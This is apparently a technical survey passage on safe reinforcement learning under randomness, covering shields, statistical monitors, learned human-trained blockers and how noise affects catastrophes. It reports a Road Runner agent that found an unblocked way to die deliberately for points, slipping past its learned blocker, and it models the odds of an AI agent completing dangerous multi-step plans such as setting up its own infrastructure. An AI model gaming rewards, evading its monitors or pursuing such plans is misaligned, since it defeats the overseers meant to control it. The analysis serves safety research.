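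Estimating risk from the agent's own experience creates a dilemma that doesn't arise with a simulator. Suppose the data puts the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the range never narrows, even if the true risk is only 10%. The shield blocks both actions known to be dangerous and actions the agent has tried too rarely to judge. An optimistic shield would use the 10% figure and let the agent gather more data, but the agent might cause a catastrophe in the process.

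Brorholt and colleagues mostly use a robust shield, but let the agent pick a random action in 5% of steps, even one the shield would block. The shield therefore offers no firm protection during training. They also calculate the ranges with a method that needs less data than Hoeffding's inequality but gives no guarantee. Ranges based on Hoeffding's inequality sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find any action that met the limit.

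The results varied widely among the five test environments. In one, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Its final policy crashed in 99.2% of runs without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield, but the shielded agent's average reward was about 8, compared with 30 without the shield. In another environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead kept the agent out of danger completely, but with a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of runs ended in harm.

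The shield was least successful in a simulation of an aircraft that has to avoid another plane whose altitude changes at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% limit that the shield applies to individual actions. The other plane's behaviour took a lot of data to learn, so the shield rarely found an action within the limit and usually had to allow the ones that looked safest. The agent had found a mediocre route early on and flown it many times, so the ranges for that route were narrow. It had hardly tried better routes, so their ranges were wide and they looked more dangerous. The shield therefore kept sending the agent back to the mediocre route.

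More frequent updates made this worse. When the software rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes, the aircraft's final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of runs, compared with 7.0% when it rebuilt the shield every 2,000 episodes. Near the gravity well, frequent updates instead produced a final policy that never crashed but had a negative average reward.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, which may have been wrong from the start or become outdated as the environment changed. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that watch the agent's run and raise an alarm if it doesn't fit the model.

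The monitor works like a gambler who bets against the model. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes everything it has at each step. A bet assigns a payoff e(s′) to every possible next state, and it counts as fair if

Σ p(s′) e(s′) ≤ 1

for every set of probabilities p that the model considers possible. If the next state is s′, the monitor's money is multiplied by e(s′). As long as the model is right, the money can't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises the alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long the run lasts.

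In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line. Under the model, each move succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. Suppose the agent always tries to go right, and the monitor uses a bet that pays 1.1 if the move succeeds and 0.4 if it fails. The bet is fair because its average payoff under the model is at most 0.995 (0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4). With the wind, the monitor's money grows by about 4.5% per step in the long run and reaches 20 units after about 67 steps.

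In practice, a monitor starts without information about the wind and has to learn which actions to block. Kurečka and colleagues compared several designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to go left 90% of the time. A monitor given the true wind would need about 130 steps on average. One that learned separately for every cell and action took about 2,100, because it had to relearn the wind in each cell. One that used the agent's position and direction of movement could pool evidence from all the cells and took about 350.

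Another design used only the probability that the model had assigned to each outcome. It took about 1,200 steps to detect the wind, and it could not detect the wind at all if the agent tried to go left and right equally often. In that case, the failure rates of 5% in one direction and 45% in the other average out to the 25% that the model predicts.

Whether an alarm comes soon enough depends on how often the model's error leads to harmless events that the monitor can observe. In the earlier example, a ten-cell margin was set for a 25% failure rate when the true rate was 35%, which gave a 24% chance of a fall over 10,000 approaches. The best possible bet would raise the alarm after roughly 120 "stop" commands, when the chance of a fall is still only about 0.3%. The monitor is useful here because failed stops are common and the margin makes nearly all of them harmless. If the model were wrong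 only about a rare catastrophic event, there would be no real evidence of the error until that event happened.

### Checking that an escape route is still open

An alarm also has to come while the agent can still reach safety. Control engineers had already developed a runtime check for this, called model predictive shielding. Before a learned controller acts, the shield checks whether a simpler backup controller could still rescue the system from the resulting state. For a driving robot, the backup might brake to a halt. If the backup could rescue the system, the learned controller keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Because the shield checks only the next state, it doesn't need a map of all the dangerous ones.

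One simulation of the backup controller is enough to check whether it can keep the agent safe after a proposed action, but only if the system is deterministic. To handle random disturbances, Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate the backup controller many times and draw a box around all the states reached at each time step. The shield approves the action only if no box contains an unsafe state and the last box lies within a region where a simple controller can keep the system stable.

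This check can be wrong because the real rescue takes a path outside the boxes, or because the simulations were unrepresentative and made the boxes too small. Li and Bastani choose the number of simulations to keep the probability of each error below a set limit. But the limit on a failed rescue applies each time the backup controller takes over, so the total risk grows if that happens often. They assume that the shield knows how the system moves and how the disturbances are distributed. If the real wind is stronger than the simulated wind, the boxes will be too small however many simulations the shield runs.

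## Training a blocker from examples

A shield's guarantee depends on a model of the environment, but people can often recognise a dangerous action without one. Saunders and colleagues published an experiment in 2017 in which people blocked an agent's dangerous actions for a few hours, and a neural network then learned to make the same decisions.

### Four and a half hours of human blocking

The experiment used three Atari games and defined one catastrophe in each. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the player's gun. In Road Runner, where the player is a bird running from a coyote, it was losing a life on the first level. Without an overseer, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

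Each run began with an untrained agent and a slowed-down game. For about 4.5 hours, one of two researchers acted as the human overseer, watching every frame and blocking catastrophic actions. The software recorded each screen, the action the agent proposed and whether the human blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to predict the human's decision. The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker blocks any action that scores above a cut-off. The researchers cared much more about missed catastrophes than false alarms, so their method starts with a very low cut-off and raises it only until the agent can learn the game. The blocker then replaced the human for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

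A blocker also needs a way to replace the actions it blocks. In Pong, it sent "up" instead, and in Space Invaders, it kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the blocker accepted its choice.

The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

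For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no blocker after the human phase. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate never seemed to approach zero. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. It stopped one of them every time, even though that agent had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden strip.

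Pong was easy because the catastrophe depends only on the paddle's height, which is visible. Space Invaders was harder because the agent starts on the left of the screen. Once the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the human would have needed 70 hours to collect enough examples, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

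### The Road Runner exploit

The low death rate in Road Runner came from a second attempt at training a blocker. Learning agents sometimes find that dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they can earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The first blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and the death rate was very low early in training. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it there. This position looked different from the others, which is presumably why the blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer.

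Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A blocker's accuracy on recorded examples can be misleading, because the agent keeps trying new actions. If a dangerous action earns points and gets past the blocker, the agent learns to repeat it, so an error that was rare in the recorded examples can become common.

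### How much human time it takes

The time a person has to spend watching is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the network needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the strip. Once it had learned to avoid the strip, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the strip would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge.

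Randomness can raise ρ in the same way. Suppose a danger can arise only after a chance event that happens once in 1,000 steps, like the jumps between cities in the modified BankHeist. Even if the agent made a catastrophic choice every time the event happened, collecting 120 examples would take almost 27 hours at the Pong labelling speed. If the event happened once in 100,000 steps, collecting them would again take 110 days.

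### Random choices by the agent

One table in the paper varies the randomness of the agent, but not of the environment. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know why an agent that had mastered Pong still occasionally tried to enter the strip. The agent might have done so because it chose its actions at random, using probabilities from its network, or because it was forgetting what it had learned. They tested these explanations by making the agent always choose its most probable action, switching off further learning, or doing both.

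| How the agent chose actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, by probability | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 |

Removing the random choices did not lower the catastrophe rate while the agent was still learning. The rate fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid the strip, it no longer receives the penalty, and its network gradually changes. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

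If Pong was deterministic here, the zero in the last row could come from a single game played over and over.

### How random were the games?

The paper does not mention sticky actions. Its experiments used the Atari games in Gym, a software library from OpenAI that offered several versions of each game. Gym's documentation describes two sources of randomness, sticky actions and random frame skips. According to a later table from the Farama Foundation, the plain "v0" version of a game has both, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. The version labelled "Deterministic" has neither and holds each action for exactly four frames.

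The available evidence suggests but does not establish that the researchers used versions of the games that carried out commands reliably. Their Pong and Road Runner agents were based on OpenAI's *universe starter agent*, and the example in its instructions runs a "Deterministic" version of Pong. For Space Invaders, the paper's appendix gives a frame skip of four, which suggests that the skips were not random. *Human intervention reinforcement learning*, the introduction by Evans, Firoiu and colleagues to their code, confirms that the code uses Gym and the starter agent but does not name a version of the games.

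If the games were sticky after all, the overseers must have blocked actions slightly early. With 25% stickiness, a correction sent on the last possible frame takes effect too late a quarter of the time, so the chance of 120 such corrections all working is practically zero. People who had seen a few corrections arrive late would probably start blocking earlier, and the network would learn the same margin from their examples without anyone calculating it. The lack of catastrophes in Pong therefore shows only that either the game had little randomness or the overseers' margin was wide enough.

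### Labelling by outcome or by judgement

Saunders and colleagues trained their network on judgement labels, which record whether a person thought an action should be blocked. A blocker can instead be trained on outcome labels, which record whether a catastrophe followed. In a deterministic environment, an action that leads straight to a catastrophe is always labelled "fatal". In a random environment, a reckless action can be labelled "safe" through good luck, and a sound action "fatal" through bad luck.

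Suppose an action is fatal 10% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the data contains about 900 "safe" labels and 100 "fatal" ones for the same action in the same situation. The contradiction does no harm in itself. Researchers usually train such networks to minimise the cross-entropy loss, whose average for this action is

−0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q),

where q is the network's score. The loss is lowest at q = 0.1, so with enough data the score approaches the true risk. Whether the blocker stops the action then depends on the cut-off.

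| Cut-off | What happens to the 10% action | Highest possible risk over 20 allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Allowed | practically 100% |
| 20% | Allowed | 98.8% |
| 5% | Blocked | 64% |
| 1% | Blocked | 18% |
| 0.1% | Blocked | 2% |

A 50% cut-off, the natural choice for deciding whether a picture shows a cat, always allows an action that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the agent takes that action 20 times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88%. A lower cut-off is safer but requires much more data. To show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.1%, the agent would have to take it about 3,000 times without a catastrophe.

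With little data, whether the network learns that an action is dangerous depends on luck. If an action is fatal 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all be labelled "safe". It takes 44 attempts to bring this chance below 1%, and those attempts will cause four or five catastrophes on average. Outcome labels are therefore practical only in a simulator or for harms that an overseer can tolerate during training.

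Judgement labels avoid this problem, because the overseer can block the action the first time the agent proposes it. If the overseer blocks it in all 1,000 examples, the score approaches 1 and any reasonable cut-off stops the action. The overseer doesn't need to know that the risk is 10%, only that it is too high. But if the overseer underestimates the risk and always allows the action, the score approaches 0 and no useful cut-off will stop it.

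The blocker's score also measures how often people object to an action, rather than how likely the action is to cause a catastrophe. If different overseers block an action 70% of the time, a network trained on their judgements gives it a score of 0.7, but the true risk could be 1% or 60%. A safety threshold of 5% therefore can't be applied directly to the score. Outcomes don't correct the labels either, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done.

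Some standard ways of preparing data also work differently with the two kinds of label. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues looked for labeling mistakes by finding frames where the network's output differed from the human's label. This makes sense when a person should give the same answer every time. With outcome labels, the 100 fatal results of the 10% action would look like mistakes, and relabeling them as safe would remove all the evidence that the action is dangerous.

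They also gave the blocked and allowed examples equal total weight, to make up for the rarity of blocked ones. With outcome labels, this changes the level of risk that the cut-off corresponds to. If one record in 166 is fatal, equal weighting multiplies the odds of "fatal" by 165, so the 10% action gets a score of about 95%. A cut-off of 50% then blocks every action with a risk above 1 in 166, or 0.6%. That limit may be sensible, but its value depends on how often the agent caused catastrophes while collecting the data.

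### A database of past mistakes

A simpler kind of learned blocker keeps a database of every catastrophic action and blocks each one whenever the same situation recurs. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, added such a database to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and called the result ShieldPPO. They accept that an agent in an unknown environment will make some catastrophic mistakes and aim to keep it from repeating them.

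The test environment is a grid where some squares may contain lava. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava arrangements. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for the arrangement, so it can't learn what lava looks like and has to learn about each common arrangement separately. Reaching the goal adds 10 points, and stepping into lava subtracts 1,000.

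ShieldPPO quickly found the best route and never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes, and most produced agents that hardly moved. When ten agents shared one database, they learned the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate databases.

These results depend on the agent finding out after each action whether it really was a mistake. Shperberg and colleagues call this a strong assumption and point out that in a stochastic environment an action may lead to catastrophe only sporadically. If the database had to rely on outcomes instead, one unlucky result would ban a good action forever. An action with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per use would have a 63% chance of being banned within 1,000 uses. Sharing the database would spread these mistaken bans as fast as correct ones.

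This can be dangerous in the sticky corridor. For an agent running in cell 10, the best action is "stop", which fails a quarter of the time. The first time it fails, the database bans "stop" in that state and leaves only "run", which always leads over the edge. The database never bans "run" for an agent already running in cell 9, because that action never causes a fall directly.

Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the real mistake by running a simulator backward to the action that made the harm unavoidable. In the sticky corridor, this search would not find any mistake before cell 10, because until then "stop" always has some chance of working in time. Somebody would have to decide how high the risk must be before an action counts as a mistake. For future work, the researchers propose a similar approach that estimates how bad an action's worst outcomes are and treats the riskiest actions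 as mistakes.

### Blockers in unfamiliar levels

A neural network can sometimes recognise a familiar danger in a new place, while a database only helps in situations it already contains. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues tested this in small grids with one lava square and one goal. They trained agents on a limited number of layouts, then gave them a single attempt at each new one. Ordinary DQN agents still walked into lava in new layouts after training on 1,000 others.

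The researchers then trained a blocker on outcome labels from the agent's own experience. It reduced catastrophes in new layouts. With more than 100 training layouts, however, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than agents without it, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves, and the episode ended if it blocked every move.

Outcome labels were reliable here because the harm came exactly one step after the dangerous move, and chance affected only the layout. On a slippery grid, the same training would produce the mixed labels described above. The blocker in the paper's illustration uses a 50% cut-off, which would allow a move with a 10% chance of sliding into lava.

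Kenton and colleagues also studied CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. An agent that misjudges a jump can't save itself in mid-air, so the fatal decision comes several steps before the harm. The researchers didn't test the blocker in this game. They tried combining the decisions of five separately trained agents, but this did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

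The five agents were more useful for deciding when to call a human. Each one estimated its future reward, and the researchers combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five estimates into a warning signal,

U = αμ + βσ,

where α and β are adjustable weights. For agents trained on only ten levels, including σ made it easier to predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels.

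Disagreement among agents is a sign of missing knowledge, but it is a poor measure of chance. If all five had seen thousands of examples of a jump that fails 10% of the time, they would agree on its value and σ would be small, even though the jump would be just as dangerous. An overseer who relied only on disagreement would be called to unfamiliar situations but would miss risky actions that the agents had seen many times.

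### Learning to predict instead of learning to refuse

Outcome labels are difficult to attach to actions but much clearer on states, since a gun is either overheated or not. A learned model can then estimate how likely each action is to lead to a harmful state. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* uses this approach with DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model of its game. A second network learns to predict which states break the safety rules, and a backup policy learns to avoid them.

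Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures in the world model. A safety critic helps these simulations cover two seconds of play. At the paper's settings, the agent keeps control only if at least 99% of the futures are safe, so at most five can be unsafe.

In Assault, violations during training fell 27%, from 11,726 to 8,579. In Seaquest, a submarine game with a limited supply of oxygen, they fell 69%, from 15,697 to 4,889. The best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest. The researchers trained each agent only once, for 40 million frames, so some of these differences may be luck. The shield also has to learn from violations before it can predict them, and thousands still occurred in both games, which would be unacceptable if each one were a real catastrophe.

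A learned model can also err on the side of caution. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that raise an alarm when the risk of harm within a fixed number of steps is too high. In one test, a plane comes in to land while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor sees the vehicles' positions only through noisy sensors. The monitor learns a range for each transition probability and reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges and its observations.

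The ranges start wide and narrow as data comes in. If a range runs from l to u and carries the weight of n earlier observations, and an event then happens k times in N new attempts, the new limits are

(nl + k) / (n + N) and (nu + k) / (n + N).

For example, suppose the range for a failed "stop" starts at 1% to 99% with a weight of 10, and "stop" then fails in 25 of 100 attempts. The new range is about 23% to 32%, much narrower than the 11% to 39% from Hoeffding's inequality. If new data falls outside the current range, the method gives the old range less weight to adapt faster. But the researchers prove only that the ranges converge to the true probabilities in the long run, so a range may miss the true value after any particular number of attempts.

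Each monitor was compared with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities but sees the same noisy observations. In a test with two robots, a monitor that used single estimates of the probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, though usually only slightly. The cautious monitor, which used ranges instead, almost always overestimated it. The two monitors differed most in an artificial test with very rare situations. With few examples of these, the single estimates were sometimes far too low, while the ranges stayed wide and kept the reported risk high.

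They also tested two monitors that learned directly from recorded observations, without a model of the environment. One, based on conformal prediction, was very inaccurate, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its being designed for deterministic systems. The other, a simple regression, also had trouble matching the ideal monitor. The models had an advantage, however, because their designers supplied the relevant variables and the list of possible transitions. When the researchers left out some variables in a snakes-and-ladders test, even the cautious monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. In the larger airport tests, learning either didn't finish within 12 hours or produced monitors far from the ideal.

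### Asking for help where mistakes are irreversible

All of these methods need examples of harm or of a person preventing it. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a human could save time by watching only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, but warned that the rule for calling the human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives conditions under which such a rule can work, including in random environments.

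The agent learns only from its mentor's judgements, so a lucky escape can't teach it that a reckless action is safe. It gets no feedback about risk, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

To reuse advice, the agent has to assume that similar situations call for similar actions. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. The assumption is that

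|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.05 apart, using the advice from one in the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point.

Under this and some further assumptions about the mentor's policy and the sequence of situations, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less and less often. The decline can be very slow, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on the number of requests in T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 requests if n is 1, and about 530,000, more than half the steps, if n is 10.

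To know when to ask, the agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which the researchers compare to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs. In Road Runner, such a detector would have had to flag the top of the screen as new. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor accepts a 10% risk may learn to accept it too.

### Changing the amount of randomness

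A direct test of how randomness affects a blocker would vary only how often commands fail, keep the game, the agent and the safety threshold fixed, and count the catastrophes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related experiment on a slippery grid with lava. It compares agents trained without a shield to agents trained with shields set to safety thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The threshold determined how far the shield kept the agent from the lava. The comparison did not vary how slippery the floor was, so it doesn't measure the effect of randomness.

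We can calculate what the direct test would show in the corridor. Suppose one blocker learned on a dry floor and first sends "stop" in the last cell. Another learned from a person used to 25% stickiness and first sends "stop" where five repeats in a row would carry the agent over the edge. The table shows the chance of at least one fall in 100 approaches with each blocker, if neither is retrained.

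| Stickiness | Trained on a dry floor | Trained with 25% stickiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | practically 100% | 0.1% |
| 25% | practically 100% | 9% |
| 50% | practically 100% | 96% |

The blocker from the dry floor had a perfect record in training, but even 1% stickiness makes it more likely than not to fail. The other blocker works well with less randomness than it was trained on, but doubling the stickiness makes a fall almost certain. If people relabelled the examples at each level of stickiness, they would presumably block earlier as the stickiness increased. The number of falls might then hardly change, and the extra randomness would lower the agent's score instead. Researchers would have to report both falls and score to show how much harder randomness had made the task.

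## Whether randomness can make prevention easier

In most of the examples so far, randomness has made catastrophes harder to prevent, but it could also help. Noise might make a harmful plan fail, lead an agent to stay further from danger, or expose the agent and its blocker to situations they would otherwise never encounter in training.

### Plans that need exact timing

Suppose a harmful plan has n steps, and each step works with probability q, independently of the others. If any single failure ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability qⁿ. A little randomness can therefore make a long plan very likely to fail. If each step works 95% of the time, a 100-step plan succeeds only about 0.6% of the time.

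This is why the Brute, which replayed memorised games, did badly with sticky actions. Sticky actions could also prevent some behaviour that overseers don't want. Machado and colleagues mention a bug in Q*bert that an agent can exploit with a perfectly timed series of moves. Random starting states wouldn't rule this out, but with sticky actions the agent would rarely get the timing right.

But an agent that watches the results of its actions can often correct an error, so ordinary learning agents lost little performance under sticky actions. In tests by Castro and colleagues, an agent called Rainbow seemed to play Space Invaders better with sticky actions. Harmful behaviour can withstand them just as well. For example, the Road Runner agent that waited in a corner to die probably didn't need exact timing.

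How much protection noise gives depends on how much progress a failure destroys. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models dangerous tasks that an AI agent might attempt, such as setting up its own infrastructure, as chains of milestones that the agent must pass in order. A failure may send the agent back to the beginning, send it back to its last checkpoint, or leave it where it is.

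We can apply their model to a plan of 20 steps that each work 75% of the time. The average number of attempts it takes to get n successes in a row is

(1/qⁿ − 1) / (1 − q).

An agent that has to start again after every failure therefore needs about 1,260 attempts on average. With a checkpoint after every five steps, it needs about 51. If it never loses progress, it needs about 27, compared with 20 without noise.

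The difference is even larger when the agent has little chance of passing each milestone. Let p be that chance, k the number of milestones and B the number of attempts. When Bp is small, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues put the chance of completing the task at about Bpᵏ if every failure erases all progress, and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps its progress. With four milestones, a 0.1% chance of passing each and 100 attempts, the agent's chance of completing the task is about 1 in 10 billion if failures erase progress and about 4 in a million if they don't. Noise is therefore poor protection against a plan whose early gains last, such as one that starts with stealing a password.

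### Keeping away from the edge

Cliff walking, a textbook example by Sutton and Barto, shows how noise can make an agent more careful. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses one point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves.

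During training, the agent chooses a random direction in 10% of its moves. Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each move, they adjust this estimate towards a target, which depends on the reward r and the next state s′:

SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

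In SARSA's target, a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if it is random. Q-learning instead assumes the agent will take the best action it knows.

SARSA's estimates therefore include the effect of the agent's random moves. A quarter of these go down, so an agent at the edge steps off with probability 2.5% per move. Over the ten cells above the cliff, the chance of a fall is 22%, an average loss of about 22 points. A route one row higher takes two more moves, but the agent falls only if it randomly moves down twice in quick succession, which happens in roughly 0.6% of crossings. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the edge route, which would be best for an agent that never moved at random, and earns less during training because it keeps falling.

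Noise in the environment would make Q-learning careful too. If wind caused the slips, they would change which state follows each action, and Q-learning's estimates account for that.

But the agent keeps only as much distance as the training noise makes worthwhile. If the share of random moves gradually falls to zero during training, SARSA also ends up on the edge route. If the noise gets stronger after training, the margin may be too small. For example, if wind pushed an agent down a fifth of the time on the route one row above the edge, it would fall on about a third of its crossings. A different kind of noise can make the margin useless, as wind would for an agent standing still at the edge of the sticky corridor.

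In cliff walking, the agent also learns by falling many times and losing points each time. An overseer can't allow the falls if they are real catastrophes, and if they carry no penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid them. A blocker like the one Saunders and colleagues used could solve both problems by stopping each attempt to step off and penalizing the agent for it. SARSA would presumably learn the same detour from these penalties.

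Training an agent in the same noise it will later face doesn't always produce a better agent. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, built 60 versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids. In some, they altered the transition probabilities so that the game occasionally jumped to a state that no normal move could reach. When tested in the noisy game, agents trained without the added noise often scored higher than agents trained with it. The researchers compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind.

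The paper's explanation is that noise-free training works well if it leads the agent to try much the same actions in the same states as noisy training would. On average, agents trained with and without noise explored more differently in the games where the noise-trained agents did better. The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the gap in reward. Under the paper's definition of the gap, these positive numbers would mean the opposite, that noise-free training did relatively better where exploration differed more, but this is probably a sign error.

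The type of noise may also matter. Bono and colleagues spread it thinly over all the game's states and redrew it before each game, so staying away from a ghost would hardly have protected Pac-Man from a random jump. The result was similar when ghosts could teleport. In cliff walking, by contrast, each slip moves the agent by one cell, so staying farther from the edge makes a fall less likely. The researchers also measured average reward rather than deaths, so their results don't show which agents were safer.

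### Seeing more of the environment

In a deterministic game with a fixed start, an agent with a fixed policy sees the same screens every time it plays. Noise pushes it into other situations. Machado and colleagues reproduce Hausknecht and Stone's results from 61 Atari games, which used agents whose networks an evolutionary algorithm had produced. Agents trained without randomness did much worse when the researchers added a little randomness. Agents trained with it coped better with several kinds of noise but scored lower in the deterministic games.

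Noise can also make up for too little exploration. *MDP Playground* (2019), which tests learning algorithms in small artificial environments, found that random transitions lowered scores more during training than in later evaluation. One algorithm, A3C, seemed to benefit from the noise, perhaps because it explored too little without it.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tested the idea on language-model agents that serve customers and use software tools. They added noise to the training tasks by making simulated users give vague or contradictory instructions and making tools return errors, incomplete results or false information. At most half of the practice attempts were noisy, and the researchers increased the noise only once the agent did nearly as well with it as without it. The table shows the average percentage of food-delivery tasks that the smaller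 of their two models completed.

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in up to half of attempts, gradually increased | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with a controlled amount of noise improved both scores, but adding noise to every training attempt removed most of the benefit of training. In noisy retail tasks, the agent trained with controlled noise used tools 11.4 times per task, compared with 13.7 for an agent trained without noise, so an overseer would have fewer actions to check. However, the tests measured whether the agents completed tasks and did not measure whether they avoided harm.

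A blocker most needs examples from just before a catastrophe, but ordinary noise may produce very few of them. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent faults in the same step, each with a 1% chance. That happens once in a million steps on average, so collecting 120 examples, the number Saunders and colleagues used for Pong, would take about 120 million steps.

In a simulator, designers can make the faults more common. If each fault has a 10% chance of occurring at each step, they all coincide about once in 1,000 steps, and collecting 120 examples takes only about 120,000 steps. A blocker trained on the outcomes would overestimate the risk unless the designers corrected for the higher fault rates. This method also covers only the faults the designers thought of, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their two kinds of noise leave out many others.

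### Telling bad luck from a bad decision

Randomness makes prevention harder mainly by obscuring causes. In a deterministic environment, an investigator can replay a run with one action changed and see whether the catastrophe still happens. They can also run two policies once each from the same starting state to see which avoids it. In a random environment, they have to estimate each policy's accident rate from many runs.

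Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of patients that a medical trial needs in each of two groups. It works equally well for runs of two policies with accident rates p₁ and p₂:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The factor 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally safe, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To tell a 1% accident rate from a 2% rate, the investigator needs about 2,300 runs of each policy. The test itself would cause about 70 accidents. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the number rises to about 23,500 runs of each.

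An investigator who knows exactly how often each action leads to an accident may still be unable to say what caused a particular one. Suppose a careful action leads to an accident 1% of the time and a hasty one 2%. If haste never prevents an accident, half of the accidents that follow the hasty action would have happened anyway. Nothing distinguishes them from the other half, so an overseer who blames the agent for every accident will often be wrong.

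Debugging has the same problem. Suppose a repair cuts an agent's failure rate from 2% to 1%, and a tester runs the old and new versions 100 times each. There is almost a 40% chance that the repaired version will fail at least as often as the old one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement in an agent's benchmark score takes about 9 runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether a change has broken an agent, allows a test to end as "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". In its example, the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower limit of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the test can't confirm that the agent meets the standard.

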